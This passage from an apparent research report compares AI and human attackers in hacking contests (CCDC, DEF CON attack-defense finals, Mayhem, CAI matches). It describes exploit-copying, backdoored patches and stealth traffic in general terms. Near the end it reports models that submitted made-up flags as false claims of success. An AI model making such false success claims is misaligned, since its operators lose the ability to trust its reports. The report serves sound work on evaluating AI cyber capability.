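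The resulting scores are hard to interpret because a mid-ranked team can look badly beaten. The team that Qweary's crew attacked in 2026 finished sixth of the ten student teams, and Qweary calls it the best blue team the crew could have asked for. Yet it earned under 1,000 points for services, while the crew's accepted reports against it came to over 2,500. Qweary puts the crew's total at about the middle for the red team, so other teams presumably lost as much or more.

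The two figures aren't independent either. When the crew took down the team's name servers, the team could lose service points and the crew could report the same attack. The crew also had four members, the largest size, including an experienced lead and one person running two copies of an AI attack tool. A weaker defense against a smaller crew might have produced the same 2,500.

### Would they make a sound human benchmark?

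These volunteers are an obvious choice for a human red team to compare with an AI attacker, since the best of them have broken into defended networks every spring for almost twenty years. But their results would make a poor benchmark because they currently hold back on the first day, reveal themselves for fun, and adjust to the students they face. Andy Green, a lecturer quoted by Kennesaw State University (2017), thinks they should play this way because the event exists to train students, not to let attackers destroy machines. Many of the attackers in 2026 also used AI agents, so results from that year wouldn't be purely human.

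No published study seems to have tested whether several red teams get the same results against the same defenders. The closest is a Sandia National Laboratories talk, *Dispelling Myths of Red/Blue Cyber Competition Through Metrics* (Phan, 2020), about CyberForce, a student competition run by the US Department of Energy. Phan recalls that before 2018 the attackers concentrated on whichever teams were easy to hack. For the November 2019 event, Sandia gave its attackers identical laptops and a scripted attack for every scored flaw, and made them log what worked and how long it lasted.

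The organizers had planted 22 flaws, three of which never worked. On average, the attackers could use about four against a given team, and they never got into 20% of the teams. Sandia then tried a larger group of its best people, who couldn't get in either. Green, by contrast, says that student teams at CCDC always get compromised. The results probably differ because a CyberForce network had only five machines and because, as Magill says, its teams have weeks to prepare, whereas CCDC finalists have seconds.

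A benchmark can't distinguish a novice with a script from a veteran if default passwords open every network in five minutes, or if the students have closed every entrance. Attackers differ most once they are inside and have to move, hide and recover from being thrown out. Phan recommends assuming that the attacker has already broken in and testing what happens next. To start a trial at that point, organizers could run the CCDC opening script on every network, confirm that the footholds match, and give them to a human crew on some networks and to the AI attacker on others.

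Scripting the whole attack would make the test even more equal for the defending teams. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise in which professional attackers followed a fixed scenario to put equal pressure on five defending teams. A script suits a test of defenders, but in a benchmark for attackers it would remove the choices that distinguish good attackers from bad ones.

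Once the trial starts, the human crew and the AI attacker would need the same starting information, goals, hours and permission to cause damage. Organizers would have to keep the crews' size and experience constant, rule out pranks and adjustments to the pressure on defenders, and take the results from machine logs instead of tickets. The human crew should also have time to prepare its tools, because much of its effectiveness comes from its members' custom malware.

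A trial would need more than one crew and more than one run of the AI. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by AI models on a single unchanging target, without comparable human opposition. Two small models, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, fully succeeded in 85% and 56% of their runs, respectively, and GPT-4o-mini took a different path in 98 of 100 attempts. Live defenders would presumably add to that variation.

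Assigning each crew to only one blue team also makes it hard to separate the crew's skill from the team's. Suppose crew 1 takes over 12 machines on team A's network and crew 2 takes over 6 on team B's. Crew 1 may be better, or team A may be worse. If the crews then swap teams, and crew 1 takes 10 machines from B while crew 2 takes 8 from A, the results suggest that both are true, because crew 1 takes four more than crew 2 from either team, and team A loses two more than team B to either crew. Each blue team will have learned something from its first attack, so a fair test would need more pairs of teams, with half of them meeting the crews in the opposite order.

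## How does an attack-defense CTF final work?

In an attack-defense final, every team attacks every other team, so nobody has to assign attackers to targets. Each team defends its services against all the others, so all teams face nearly the same attackers.

The DEF CON final's rules change over time because a new group takes over every few years and tends to rewrite the scoring. In 2026 the Benevolent Bureau of Birds took over, having won the previous four finals as players. Georgia Tech reports that teams played for about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, and could keep working overnight. The winning team, Blue Water, drew its members from six existing teams.

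### One tick

The game runs in ticks, fixed-length intervals that lasted about six minutes in 2020. At the start of each tick, the organizers' system plants a new flag in every team's copy of every service, and the old flags expire.

The teams then try to steal the new flags before the next tick, and they automate most of this work. SRLabs describes a program, written by members of one team in the 2025 final, that ran the team's exploits against every opponent in each tick and submitted any flags it captured. The *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013) of LegitBS, which ran the event until 2017, let a team redeem each flag only once. After counting the submissions, the organizers update the scores and the next tick begins.

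Breaking in once is worth little, because attackers have to steal a new flag from each opponent every tick. An exploit that works on 15 opponents brings in 15 flags per tick, or 150 an hour if ticks last six minutes.

A team can exploit a service and still score nothing because of a technical fault. *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, by Order of the Overflow, which ran the finals from 2018 to 2021, describes a case from 2018. A team had been exploiting a service for about 45 minutes when its captain told the organizers that every flag consisted of zeros. The organizers fixed the fault but could not give the team the flags it had missed. The previous organizers, LegitBS, had prepared for some problems of this kind. LegitBS's *Finals* (2017) explains that their database recorded players' actions separately from their points, so the organizers could recalculate the scores after a hardware fault.

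### One flaw, from discovery to patch

One service in 2025 was a virtual jukebox that let players upload songs. With the right song, a player could attack the simulated devices that were listening. Teams received the program without its source code, so they first had to reverse-engineer it to learn what it did.

In the second of the jukebox's three stages, one device was a laptop that recorded the music on a simulated hard disk. The SRLabs player's team soon found a flaw in how the program managed its memory, but could not trigger it. Another team could, and when it attacked, its song appeared in the recorded traffic that the victims were allowed to read. The SRLabs player's team tried the captured song on its own test copy, saw that it triggered the flaw, and built an exploit around it. The players learned why the song worked only after the final. Certain sounds can make a real hard disk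 fail, and this song had caused at least 16 failed writes on the simulated disk.

The first stage had been easier to copy. Nobody on the team had the knowledge of audio modulation it required, so they replayed a rival's attack unchanged and collected flags with it, as many other teams did. An AI attacker could also earn attack points by recognizing and repeating another team's attack, and its score would not show whether it could have found the flaw itself.

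To copy an attack, a team first has to find it among the other traffic. Jeffxx's *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis* describes how one finalist did this in 2014. The team kept a list of its expired flags and when they had leaked, searched the outgoing traffic for them, and then examined what the attacker had sent over the same connection. Newer software partly automates the search by labeling every connection through which a flag left. Attackers respond by disguising their traffic, and according to SRLabs, many teams have special tools for this.

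The delay before victims can read their traffic determines how long the team that invented an exploit has it to itself. In 2013 each packet capture covered five minutes and arrived ten minutes late. With six-minute ticks, that delay would give the inventor about two ticks before a victim could begin to study the attack. The wait was much longer in 2018 and 2019. Order of the Overflow's 2018 rules, *A New Order for a New Era*, withheld a service's traffic until several teams had exploited the service heavily or the contest over it had settled down. The organizers wanted players to find flaws themselves instead of "ripping exploits off the wire".

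Once a team understands the flaw, it fixes its own copy of the program and uploads the patched version. In the 2016 and 2017 finals, the organizers gave each uploaded patch to the other teams. They took this practice from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between autonomous systems that the next section describes. Patches were public again in 2025. A team that has not found the flaw can install a rival's patch, and anyone can compare the patch with the original program for clues to the flaw.

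Copying a rival's patch is risky, however, because some teams put a backdoor in their own patches and use it to attack whoever installs them. A careful team has to analyze a rival's patch before using it, which involves much of the work of writing its own.

### The 2021 scoring formula

The rules published by Order of the Overflow (2021) combine three kinds of points. Attack and defense points come from the services described above, and the third kind comes from King of the Hill tasks, in which teams compete for the best solution to a problem and have nothing to patch. SRLabs gives the example of writing the shortest program that reads a flag, with more building blocks forbidden in each round.

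- **Attack:** 1 point for each flag stolen from another team, or half a point if the attack used a hidden route (explained below).
- **Defense:** 1 point per service in each tick in which at least one other team was exploited on that service and this team was not.
- **King of the Hill:** in each tick, 10 points for the best solution, then 6, 3, 2 and 1 for the next four places. Tied teams all get the full amount.

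The organizers divide each total by the highest total any team reached in that category, and then apply the weights:

Score = 35 × (attack ÷ best attack) + 35 × (defense ÷ best defense) + 30 × (King of the Hill ÷ best King of the Hill)

Suppose a team has 3,000 attack points and the best attacking team has 4,000. The first team's attack score is 35 × 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 26.25. If it also has 400 defense points against a best of 500, it earns another 28. If it has 600 King of the Hill points against a best of 1,000, it earns another 18, for a total of 72.25 out of 100.

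Teams can earn defense points for a service only when someone attacks it. Suppose that in a final with 16 teams, only team A can exploit a certain service, and in one tick its exploit works against ten of its 15 opponents. Team A gets ten attack points, plus a defense point because nobody exploited its own copy. The five opponents it failed to exploit get one defense point each, and the other ten get nothing. If team A had not attacked, nobody would have received a defense point for that service, however well they had patched it.

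A defense point therefore shows only that a team was not successfully attacked in a tick when another team was. The team may have fixed the flaw, or the attacker may not have tried to exploit it. In a trial these are very different results, and only a record of failed attempts could distinguish them.

The scaling also changes what each point is worth. In the example above, a stolen flag adds 0.00875 to the final score and a defense point adds 0.07, so keeping attackers out of one service for one tick is worth as much as stealing eight flags. If the best attacking team had collected 3,500 points instead of 4,000, the team with 3,000 would have received 30 points for attack instead of 26.25.

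The choice of weights can decide the winner. In 2018 the weights were 40/40/20, and Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) lists the results by category on a scale of 1,000. The last column of this table shows the totals recalculated with the 2021 weights.

| Team | Attack | Defense | King of the Hill | Total in 2018 | With 2021 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 400.0 | 376.6 | 163.7 | 940 | 925.02 |
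| PPP | 314.3 | 400.0 | 200.0 | 914 | 924.97 |
| HITCON | 214.8 | 327.9 | 183.8 | 726 | 750.59 |
| A0E | 275.1 | 400.0 | 37.2 | 712 | 646.50 |

PPP had the best result in King of the Hill and shared the best result in defense, but it still finished second because DEFKOR00T had stolen so many more flags. With the later weights, a lead of 26 points would have shrunk to a twentieth of a point. (The teams would presumably have divided their time differently if they had known that King of the Hill counted for more.)

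### Two ways to keep services working

A team could stop every attack by breaking its own service. Organizers can prevent this by running service checks throughout the game, as CCDC does. In 2013 LegitBS checked every service once per tick. A team whose service failed lost 19 points, the same as for a break-in, and LegitBS divided those points among the teams whose copies still worked. It also ran a private copy of each service to make sure the checks were sound.

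Players disliked losing points to checks they could not see. When Order of the Overflow took over in 2018, it dropped uptime from the score and began testing patches before deployment. A team uploads its patch, and the organizers install it only if tests show that the service still works. If the patch fails, the old version keeps running with the flaw still in it. The team loses no points for the failed test, but rivals can keep stealing its flags.

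A team could pass these tests with a patch that behaves well during them and then shuts the service down. So the organizers also inspected patches by hand after installing them, and threatened to disqualify anyone who cheated this way, even retroactively.

In 2020 the organizers used both methods, which caused a lot of confusion. They had designed a service called bdooos for special hardware that each team would have at its table. The pandemic moved the final online, so they set up the hardware in an office instead, but they lost access to the office two days before the start. They rewrote the service to run in an emulator. Their patch tests did not work with the emulated version, so they brought back continuous checks for this one service. If a team's copy failed a check, the team received an unusual penalty: a web page showed its flag to everyone.

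The page kept showing that flag after it had expired. When teams complained about worthless flags, the organizers correctly concluded that the service was working as intended. Then a faulty update just before the last eight-hour shift caused the system to plant new flags in the wrong place, so teams that broke into bdooos now got expired flags too.

Several hours into that shift, a team reported the problem. Its message mentioned "disclosed" flags, so the organizers assumed it meant the flags on the web page. About an hour later a second team complained, and the organizers posted a clarification about the web page. Eleven minutes after that, the second team wrote that it was exploiting the service but not getting valid flags, and the organizers began looking for a bug. A year earlier, they had built a program to detect expired flags, but because of a misunderstanding it was not running on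 every service.

The two teams, PPP and A0E, finished the final with 968 and 970 points. The organizers wrote that nobody could know how the game would have gone without the fault.

The penalty also tempted teams to crash a rival's copy, since the rival's flag would then appear on the page. The organizers thought this was pointless because every other team would see the flag as well. But they avoided giving hints, so they never explained this to the players, who were left unsure whether crashing a service on purpose was allowed. (It was not.)

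Testing patches in advance works when a patch is the only thing a defender can change. In a trial on a company network, a blue team would also close accounts, rewrite firewall rules and disconnect machines, often within minutes. The organizers could not test all of these changes beforehand, so they would need to run checks continuously and tell the teams exactly what happens when a check fails.

### Hiding an attack for half the points

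With the long delays of 2018 and 2019, teams wrote more of their own exploits but had little reason to watch their own networks. In 2020 the organizers let attackers choose whether victims could see their traffic. According to Order of the Overflow (2020), each service had a normal port and a stealth port that led to the same program. The victim could immediately read any traffic sent through the normal port but never saw traffic sent through the stealth port. Sending anything through a victim's stealth port cut the value of the flag to half a point for that tick, so a team could not hide the revealing part of an attack and then collect the flag through the normal port for full value.

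The organizers added a second rule, which shut a service down once any single team had stolen 600 flags from it. Together, the two rules discouraged secrecy. An exploit that works on all 15 opponents reaches the limit after 40 ticks, or about four hours, and earns the team 600 points if it attacks openly or 300 if it hides. An open attack earns 300 points in 20 ticks, so hiding is worthwhile only if the victims would otherwise fix the flaw within about two hours, or if the attacker badly wants to keep rivals from copying the exploit.

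In the first half of the 2020 final, teams hid almost all their attacks. Later, they seemed to decide whether to hide an attack based on whether the victim was ahead of them in the standings, whether the service was about to close, and whether the victim was good enough at reading traffic to notice. They could make these choices because the organizers gave them a nearly complete record of the game after a short delay. LegitBS, by contrast, had shown the scores on Friday, only the ranking on Saturday and nothing on Sunday.

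Hidden attacks also kept some flaws open for longer. Normally, when a flaw is hard to find but easy to exploit, the victims see the attack in their traffic and repair the flaw. With stealth ports, each team had to find such flaws on its own.

Organizers can use a stealth port to learn how much an attacker values secrecy, but not how well the attacker can hide, because the organizers hide the attack perfectly themselves. On a real network, intruders have to avoid attention through their own behavior, and a trial should require an AI attacker to do the same.

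### Keeping one exploit from deciding the final

The 600-flag limit was meant to stop a team with one very successful exploit from collecting so many points on a single service that the other services hardly mattered. LegitBS had earlier dealt with this problem through zero-sum scoring, in which points only move between teams. (It called these points "flags" and the stolen strings "tokens".) A team that was exploited on a service lost 19 points in that tick, presumably one for each of its 19 opponents that year. The teams that exploited it shared those points, so a single attacker got all 19 and three attackers got six each.

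This rewarded original work, because a team with a unique exploit did not need to share. LegitBS thought it worked especially well in 2017, when patches were public and knowledge of a flaw spread quickly.

Order of the Overflow saw the drawback of giving each team a limited stock of points for each service. Once a team's stock for a service ran out, stealing its flags there earned nothing. Slower teams soon had no points left to lose, and the ranking became "locked" near the top. The same break-in could be worth 19 points in the morning and nothing in the afternoon. This would be a serious defect in a trial, because a low score late in the day might mean that the attacker had got worse or only that its targets had no points left.

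A flag limit keeps the value of each flag constant, but it can end a service too early. Some of the 2020 services had several stages and many separate flaws. When one team exploited the first flaw very successfully, the service closed before anyone had explored the rest. In 2021 the organizers set a separate limit in advance for most services. The scoreboard marked the others with a series of colors, from green for unexploited to red for exhausted, and the organizers could retire a red service after two hours.

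Some people dislike giving organizers that choice. The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal, 2025* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two equally skilled teams each concentrate on a different service. One service closes after eight hours and the other stays open for another day. The team working on the longer-running service collects far more points, although neither team could have known which service to choose.

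The same proposal argues that the format favors large teams, because a team can split into groups that each work on a different service and hardly talk to one another. Limits on team size have done little to reduce this advantage. In 2013 teams could have only eight members, but by 2019 the limit applied only to the people at the table (Order of the Overflow, 2019), and the rest of the team could play from anywhere. The proposal adds that because services stay open overnight, teams have to choose between sleep and points for 52 hours.

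The group was applying to replace the existing format with its own, so it had an incentive to emphasize the faults. But its complaint about headcount matches what players report, and it applies even more strongly to AI agents, because anyone with enough money can run another hundred copies.

### The 2026 rebate

The 2026 organizers added a reward for detecting thefts. A team could earn back part of the points for a stolen flag if it recovered that flag from its recorded traffic. Georgia Tech does not give the size of this rebate, but it reports that one of its students built and maintained a service for Blue Water to handle the new rule. (The 2026 organizers must have changed the rest of the scoring too, since Blue Water's total was 578,103 points, far outside the old scale.)

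The rebate resembles the incident report in CCDC, which a team can also use to regain some of the points it lost to an attack. A judge has to read the report and decide whether it is good enough, whereas a program can check a rebate claim by comparing two strings. If a team lost 100 flags and recovered 60, the organizers would know that it had found the traffic for 60% of the thefts. If they also recorded when each claim arrived, they would know how long the team took.

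That is close to the measurement a trial needs, but it works only if teams cannot read their own flags in some other way. Software can also search for flags, so a high recovery rate might show that a team wrote a good search program, not that anyone became suspicious. And the team finds the flag only after losing it, when a company would already have lost its customer data.

### How this differs from defending a company

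In an attack-defense final, unlike in a company's security work, breaking into other teams' systems is one of the best ways to defend, because it shows a team how its own might fail. A team that discovers a flaw can use it against everyone else and fix its own copy at the same time.

The organizers write most of the services for the event, and each one contains flaws that teams are meant to find. In 2025 one program contained more than ten separate challenges. The 2026 services included a custom computer architecture and a reimagined web, though players also had to protect the Netscape Navigator browser from 1994. Custom programs have no published lists of known flaws and no updates from a manufacturer. An AI attacker that did well would have shown that it can find new flaws in unfamiliar software. It would not have had to trick an employee, steal a password or move from one machine to the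 next, which is much of what an intruder does inside a company.

Attackers at a CCDC try to gain full control of a machine, but LegitBS forbade this because it would have broken the game. The defenders also have fewer options. Since 2018, when the organizers took over the service machines, a team has mostly defended itself by submitting patches and cannot isolate a server or lock an account.

Organizers also ban "superman" defenses, which stop every attack without repairing anything. Some teams, for example, wrapped a service in a second program that prevented it from reading the flag. LegitBS responded by limiting access to the machines, and its successors restricted which files a patch could change and by how many bytes. Outside the game, a hospital would want to use such a defense to protect its patient records.

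According to the Overseers Collective, aggressive attacks can overload the organizers' systems, so when an attack fails, the attackers can't tell whether the service was overloaded or well defended. In 2020 the organizers reduced this problem by running a separate copy of many services for each pair of teams, so that one team's flood of connections could not block another's attack.

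## How have autonomous systems done in attack-defense contests?

An autonomous system seems to have played a whole attack-defense final against human teams only once, in 2016, when a program called Mayhem entered the DEF CON final and came last. In most attack-defense matches involving AI since then, AI agents have played each other, and most contests between AI and people have been jeopardy-style.

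### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mayhem earned its place at DEF CON by winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven systems competed for nearly $4 million. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data, they played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Rounds therefore averaged just under six minutes, about as long as a tick in the 2020 DEF CON final.

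The systems received programs they had not analyzed before. Each system had to find flaws in these programs, exploit those flaws in its rivals' copies and repair its own copies, without help from its makers. A system could lose points if its repair stopped a program from working. The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system built for the contest, so the systems did not have to handle the variety of ordinary software.

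None of these systems used a large language model. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) lists older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead to a given part of the program. These tools were very good at a narrow job, but they could not detect problems with the game itself, which mattered at DEF CON.

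Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, almost a third of the game. fuzzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, attributes the inactivity to delays in receiving data and asks whether it helped Mayhem. It may have, since every new patch risked breaking a working service. The final ranking alone doesn't show that the winner was inactive for so long.

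### Mayhem against human teams

LegitBS redesigned the 2016 DEF CON final so that a machine could take part. Its *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* explains that every challenge would be a DECREE program and that human teams would get the same machine interface as Mayhem, plus a version easier for people to use. The interface was public beforehand, and some qualifying challenges already ran on DECREE, so human teams had time to write tools. Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), the eventual winner, built a small fuzzing system.

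Mayhem finished last of the fifteen teams with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team in 14th place, while PPP scored 113,555 (LegitBS, 2016). The organizers said Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

In an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast, several people who were there describe what went wrong (Vamosi, in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*). DARPA's organizers kept their contest software secret because they feared leaks, so LegitBS had to build a separate version that was supposed to behave the same way. LegitBS had little chance to test it with Mayhem.

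The two versions recorded traffic differently. At DEF CON, the sender and receiver were swapped, so when PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP. Human players noticed the error and switched them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the data and so could not learn from the attacks it received. Alex Rebert, a co-founder of ForAllSecure, spent much of one night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes.

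LegitBS had relaxed its rules to let people work on Mayhem, so it was not fully autonomous. Its opponents were also unusual, since PPP's captain had spent two years on the Cyber Grand Challenge and knew exactly how Mayhem worked. At least one of his teammates had also played in both contests.

The challenges in the DEF CON final also suited people better. The Cyber Grand Challenge had around 100 programs, most of them easy or of medium difficulty, while the DEF CON final had at most a dozen, all very hard. Being able to examine 100 programs at once helps a machine little when there are only a few.

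Mayhem still surprised its rivals. PPP's players had found a flaw that let them crash a program, but using it to take control of the program looked like a lot of work. George Hotz, famous since his teens for unlocking his iPhone, was still trying when Mayhem used the same flaw to attack PPP. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, which PPP's captain knew would not contain backdoors.

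Rebert concluded that machines are not very flexible and that human involvement is valuable. He also thought the technical problems had made the comparison somewhat unfair. Another PPP player said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done under equal conditions. That seems right, so Mayhem's last place is weak evidence about even the 2016 technology. A single swapped field deprived Mayhem of one of its main sources of information, so trial organizers should rehearse with the AI attacker on the real infrastructure before scoring begins.

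One human team brought its own machine from the Cyber Grand Challenge and finished 10th. Rebert pointed out that nobody can say how much the people and the machine each contributed to such a result. The same is true of most contests in 2025 and 2026 where people and agents played together.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, removed the opponents. *SoK* (2026) calls it a spiritual successor to the first. Systems searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. According to Shapira, the seven finalists of 2025 found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task. These results are impressive, but they concern repair, and no system had to break into anything that someone else was defending.

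### One model on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* is the most detailed study of current AI agents in attack-defense play. Researchers from universities and Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes an agent framework called CAI, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each match had two teams, each with one agent to attack and one to defend. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

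Each team started a match with an identical, vulnerable Linux machine. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its own machine, and the attacking agent had only the address of the other team's. The agents had 15 minutes. A team could earn 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read, another 200 for one that only an administrator could read, and up to 200 for keeping its services running. The agents cost about $4 per team per match.

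The researchers counted the two teams in each match separately, which gave 46 results.

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full uptime | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense was far ahead when measured by patches alone, but 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw also lost uptime points. The researchers found that defending agents often broke services by changing things unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings.

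Twelve matches ended in draws, most often at 200 points each because neither team had captured a flag or broken a service. The study attributes three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but the match table suggests that flags decided only one. In two of the three, each team captured one flag, and the team that had kept its services running better won. In the third, the attacking agent found a password in a leftover file, logged in with it, and went on to take full control of the machine. Its team won 350 to 100 despite losing most of its own uptime points.

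These matches mostly ranked teams by how little they disrupted their own services. In one match, the only team that broke into an opponent's system lost because its own services were down part of the time.

### How far the 23 matches can be trusted

The study's main statistical claim is that AI agents were significantly better at patching than at breaking in, with a p-value of 0.019. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. The calculation treats the results as 46 separate attacks and 46 separate defenses, although each team did both. The researchers call this the cautious choice. A recalculation from their table that pairs each team's attack with its own defense supports that description, giving a slightly lower p-value of 0.017.

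The larger problem is that both teams in a match defended the same machine. If its flaw was easy to spot, both tended to patch it, so their successes were not independent. Some machines were also used in two matches. Patches outnumbered break-ins by 12 overall, and three of these repeated machines accounted for 11 of that difference. The other machines had 13 patches and 12 break-ins.

Leaving out the three machines because they favored the defenders would be unfair, so a better test keeps every machine and treats each as a single case. Randomly swapping the attack and defense totals for each machine produces a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. By this test, the defenders' advantage could easily be due to chance in which machines came up.

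The researchers also conclude that the defenders' advantage disappears once they have to keep their services running. Under that condition, attackers succeeded in 28.3% of cases and defenders in 23.9%. With so few matches, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers' favor. The researchers call this near-parity, but the range is also compatible with a large advantage for either side.

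It isn't clear that the two rates should be compared. Defenders look for flaws on a machine they control, while attackers have to break into one they don't, and a patch counted as a successful defense even if the attacker got in another way. The strictest measure of defense is also flawed, because defenders get credit when the attacker failed to find anything. Hack The Box did not publish lists of the flaws, so the researchers sometimes could not tell whether an attack had failed because of a good defense, a poor attempt or an agent that did nothing.

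Luck or a hidden difference between the two teams may also have affected the results. Both teams used the same model and the same kind of setup, yet the second team won nine of the 11 decided matches. If the teams were evenly matched, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 15. The researchers did not randomize or alternate the order in which they ran the agents, so the teams may have had an unequal start.

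The agents faced no human opponents, but human operators had to redirect agents that had lost focus and suggest other ways to connect when the attacking agent's usual tool failed. CAI's developers say later versions have fixed that fault.

The 28.3% figure is also badly out of date as an estimate of what AI attackers can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of AISI's hardened network go far beyond anything Sonnet 4 did in these matches, although nobody was defending that network. Fifteen minutes was also very little time, and one attacking agent found a way to gain more control but ran out of time before it captured a flag. Nobody can repeat the matches with a newer model on the same platform, because Hack The Box closed it in June 2025.

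Finally, the company has a stake in the result. The paper ends by recommending that defenders adopt AI quickly and use CAI to do so. To their credit, the researchers published the table these criticisms rely on.

### Head-to-head matches in CAIBench

Alias Robotics ran more matches for its own benchmark, described in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025). Each match lasted 20 minutes and used one of ten machines that the company designed. Against GPT-5, the company's model, alias1, won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. These differences mean very little because each pair of models played only one match per machine.

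The scoring again favored keeping services running. A team got 13 points per round for a working service, and the system checked services every minute. If each check was a round, a team that kept a service working for the whole match earned 260 points for it, nearly as much as the 300 points for taking over the opponent's machine completely.

The same benchmark compared whole agent products on two of the easiest machines. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as much as the next best agent, but CAI's figure combines its best scores from four matchups, while each rival's comes from only one. CAI's lead was much smaller when averaged over all four matchups, with 69.6% of the points against 42.6% for each of the next two agents.

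### An agent in the LiveCTF bracket

In August 2025, an AI agent helped the team Blue Water win LiveCTF, a knockout tournament within the DEF CON final. In each match, one player from each team races to solve a puzzle that a top player should be able to solve in about an hour. According to SRLabs, the agent solved the puzzle on its own in three of Blue Water's five matches.

Blue Water's player started the agent at the beginning of each match and then worked on the puzzle by hand. In one match, he kept working after the agent had submitted the flag, and his team and the commentators noticed this at about the same time. The team revealed little about its setup, but the SRLabs player concluded from the recordings that it ran about ten agents in parallel and had built them on Devin, a commercial AI programmer.

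Some players thought this came close to cheating, but the rules allowed it. The result shows that in 2025 agents could already find a solution faster than some of the world's best players. It is weaker evidence about attack-defense play, because players in a LiveCTF match don't repair the program or watch for intruders. Blue Water came second in the final overall, but its agent's three wins don't show how much AI contributed to the rest of that result.

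### Contests in 2026

An AI system from the university KAIST competed in the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean hacking contest. It was seventh on the first afternoon, though the ranking kept changing, according to 김 (2026), in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that it finished 18th and still fell short of human strategy and judgment on complex problems. Only 20 teams had qualified for the final (박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*).

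The system may have dropped because it collected the easy flags quickly and then got stuck, but one snapshot from the first day isn't enough to establish that. CTFtime lists the preliminary round as jeopardy-style. If the final was too, the system's placing isn't evidence of how it would do against a defender.

DEF CON 34 in August 2026 included a new side event for autonomous attackers, AI Village's *HalCTF*. Teams of up to five people wrote and submitted an agent, and could not touch the targets themselves. All the agents had to use models from one central service, so a team could not win by buying more computing power or a better model. That rule would be useful in a trial comparing agent designs. However, the targets were isolated systems without live defenders, and AI Village does not seem to have published the results.

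South Korea's government also had finalists build agents in a contest for which it awarded prizes on December 2. The 40 final teams had access to four Korean AI models, and one hidden mission required them to design agents that would analyze and solve security problems without human help (안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). People compete as builders in contests like this, so a good result reflects their engineering as well as the model.

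The main DEF CON final of 2026 would be the most interesting case, but no team seems to have published how much of its attacking or patching it left to agents. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (April 2026), AI could not solve most DEF CON challenges by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models that autumn, so this may no longer be true.

Other organizers have tried to keep AI out. The in-person final of LakeCTF, a jeopardy-style contest in Switzerland, banned language models (EPFL (2026)). Enforcing such a ban online is harder. An organizer of RITSEC 2026, sylvie, found that made-up flags often revealed AI use. When a model could not solve a challenge, it guessed a plausible flag, and the team submitted it. The organizers of a trial will also have to enforce a ban on AI if they want a purely human red team for comparison. They should also record every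 false claim of success by the AI attacker, since in a real intrusion its operator would have no scoreboard to show that the claim was false.

### The contrast with jeopardy-style contests

AI has a much stronger record in jeopardy-style contests. In a second paper, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Alias Robotics calls these contests a solved game for well-engineered agents and argues that they now measure speed more than security expertise. Its main evidence is five contests in 2025, including Neurogrid, where CAI captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000 against other AI teams. AI's results that year were less even than this argument suggests. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was 22nd when its operators stopped it after three hours and 859th of 8,129 teams by the end, and Anthropic reports that Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF that April. At Neurogrid, according to Hack The Box data summarized in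 *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), the best teams using AI worked three to four times faster than people without it, but a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. By Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, so the ranking mostly compared mixtures of people and software. Easier contests barely separate the leading teams. Shapira counts 16 teams with the maximum score at BSidesSF 2026, and Include Security complains that when speed breaks such ties, teams can buy an advantage by running more agents. Alias Robotics wants organizers to switch to attack-defense contests, which it expects to distinguish people from AI better. They may do so with human opponents, but when the company tried the format with AI on both sides, more than half the matches were draws.

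## How have AI agents done in collegiate defense competitions?

Anthropic's model Claude has defended networks in CCDC events since February 2025, working mostly on its own against the same professional attackers that students face. Attackers have used AI as a tool; in 2026 some red team members ran groups of agents, but people chose the targets and supervised the work. Only the attackers' experience with AI is directly relevant to a trial of AI attackers against human defenders. Claude's record as a defender is useful mostly because it shows how agents cope with many hours on a large, messy network, as an AI attacker would also have to.

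### Claude's placings as a blue team

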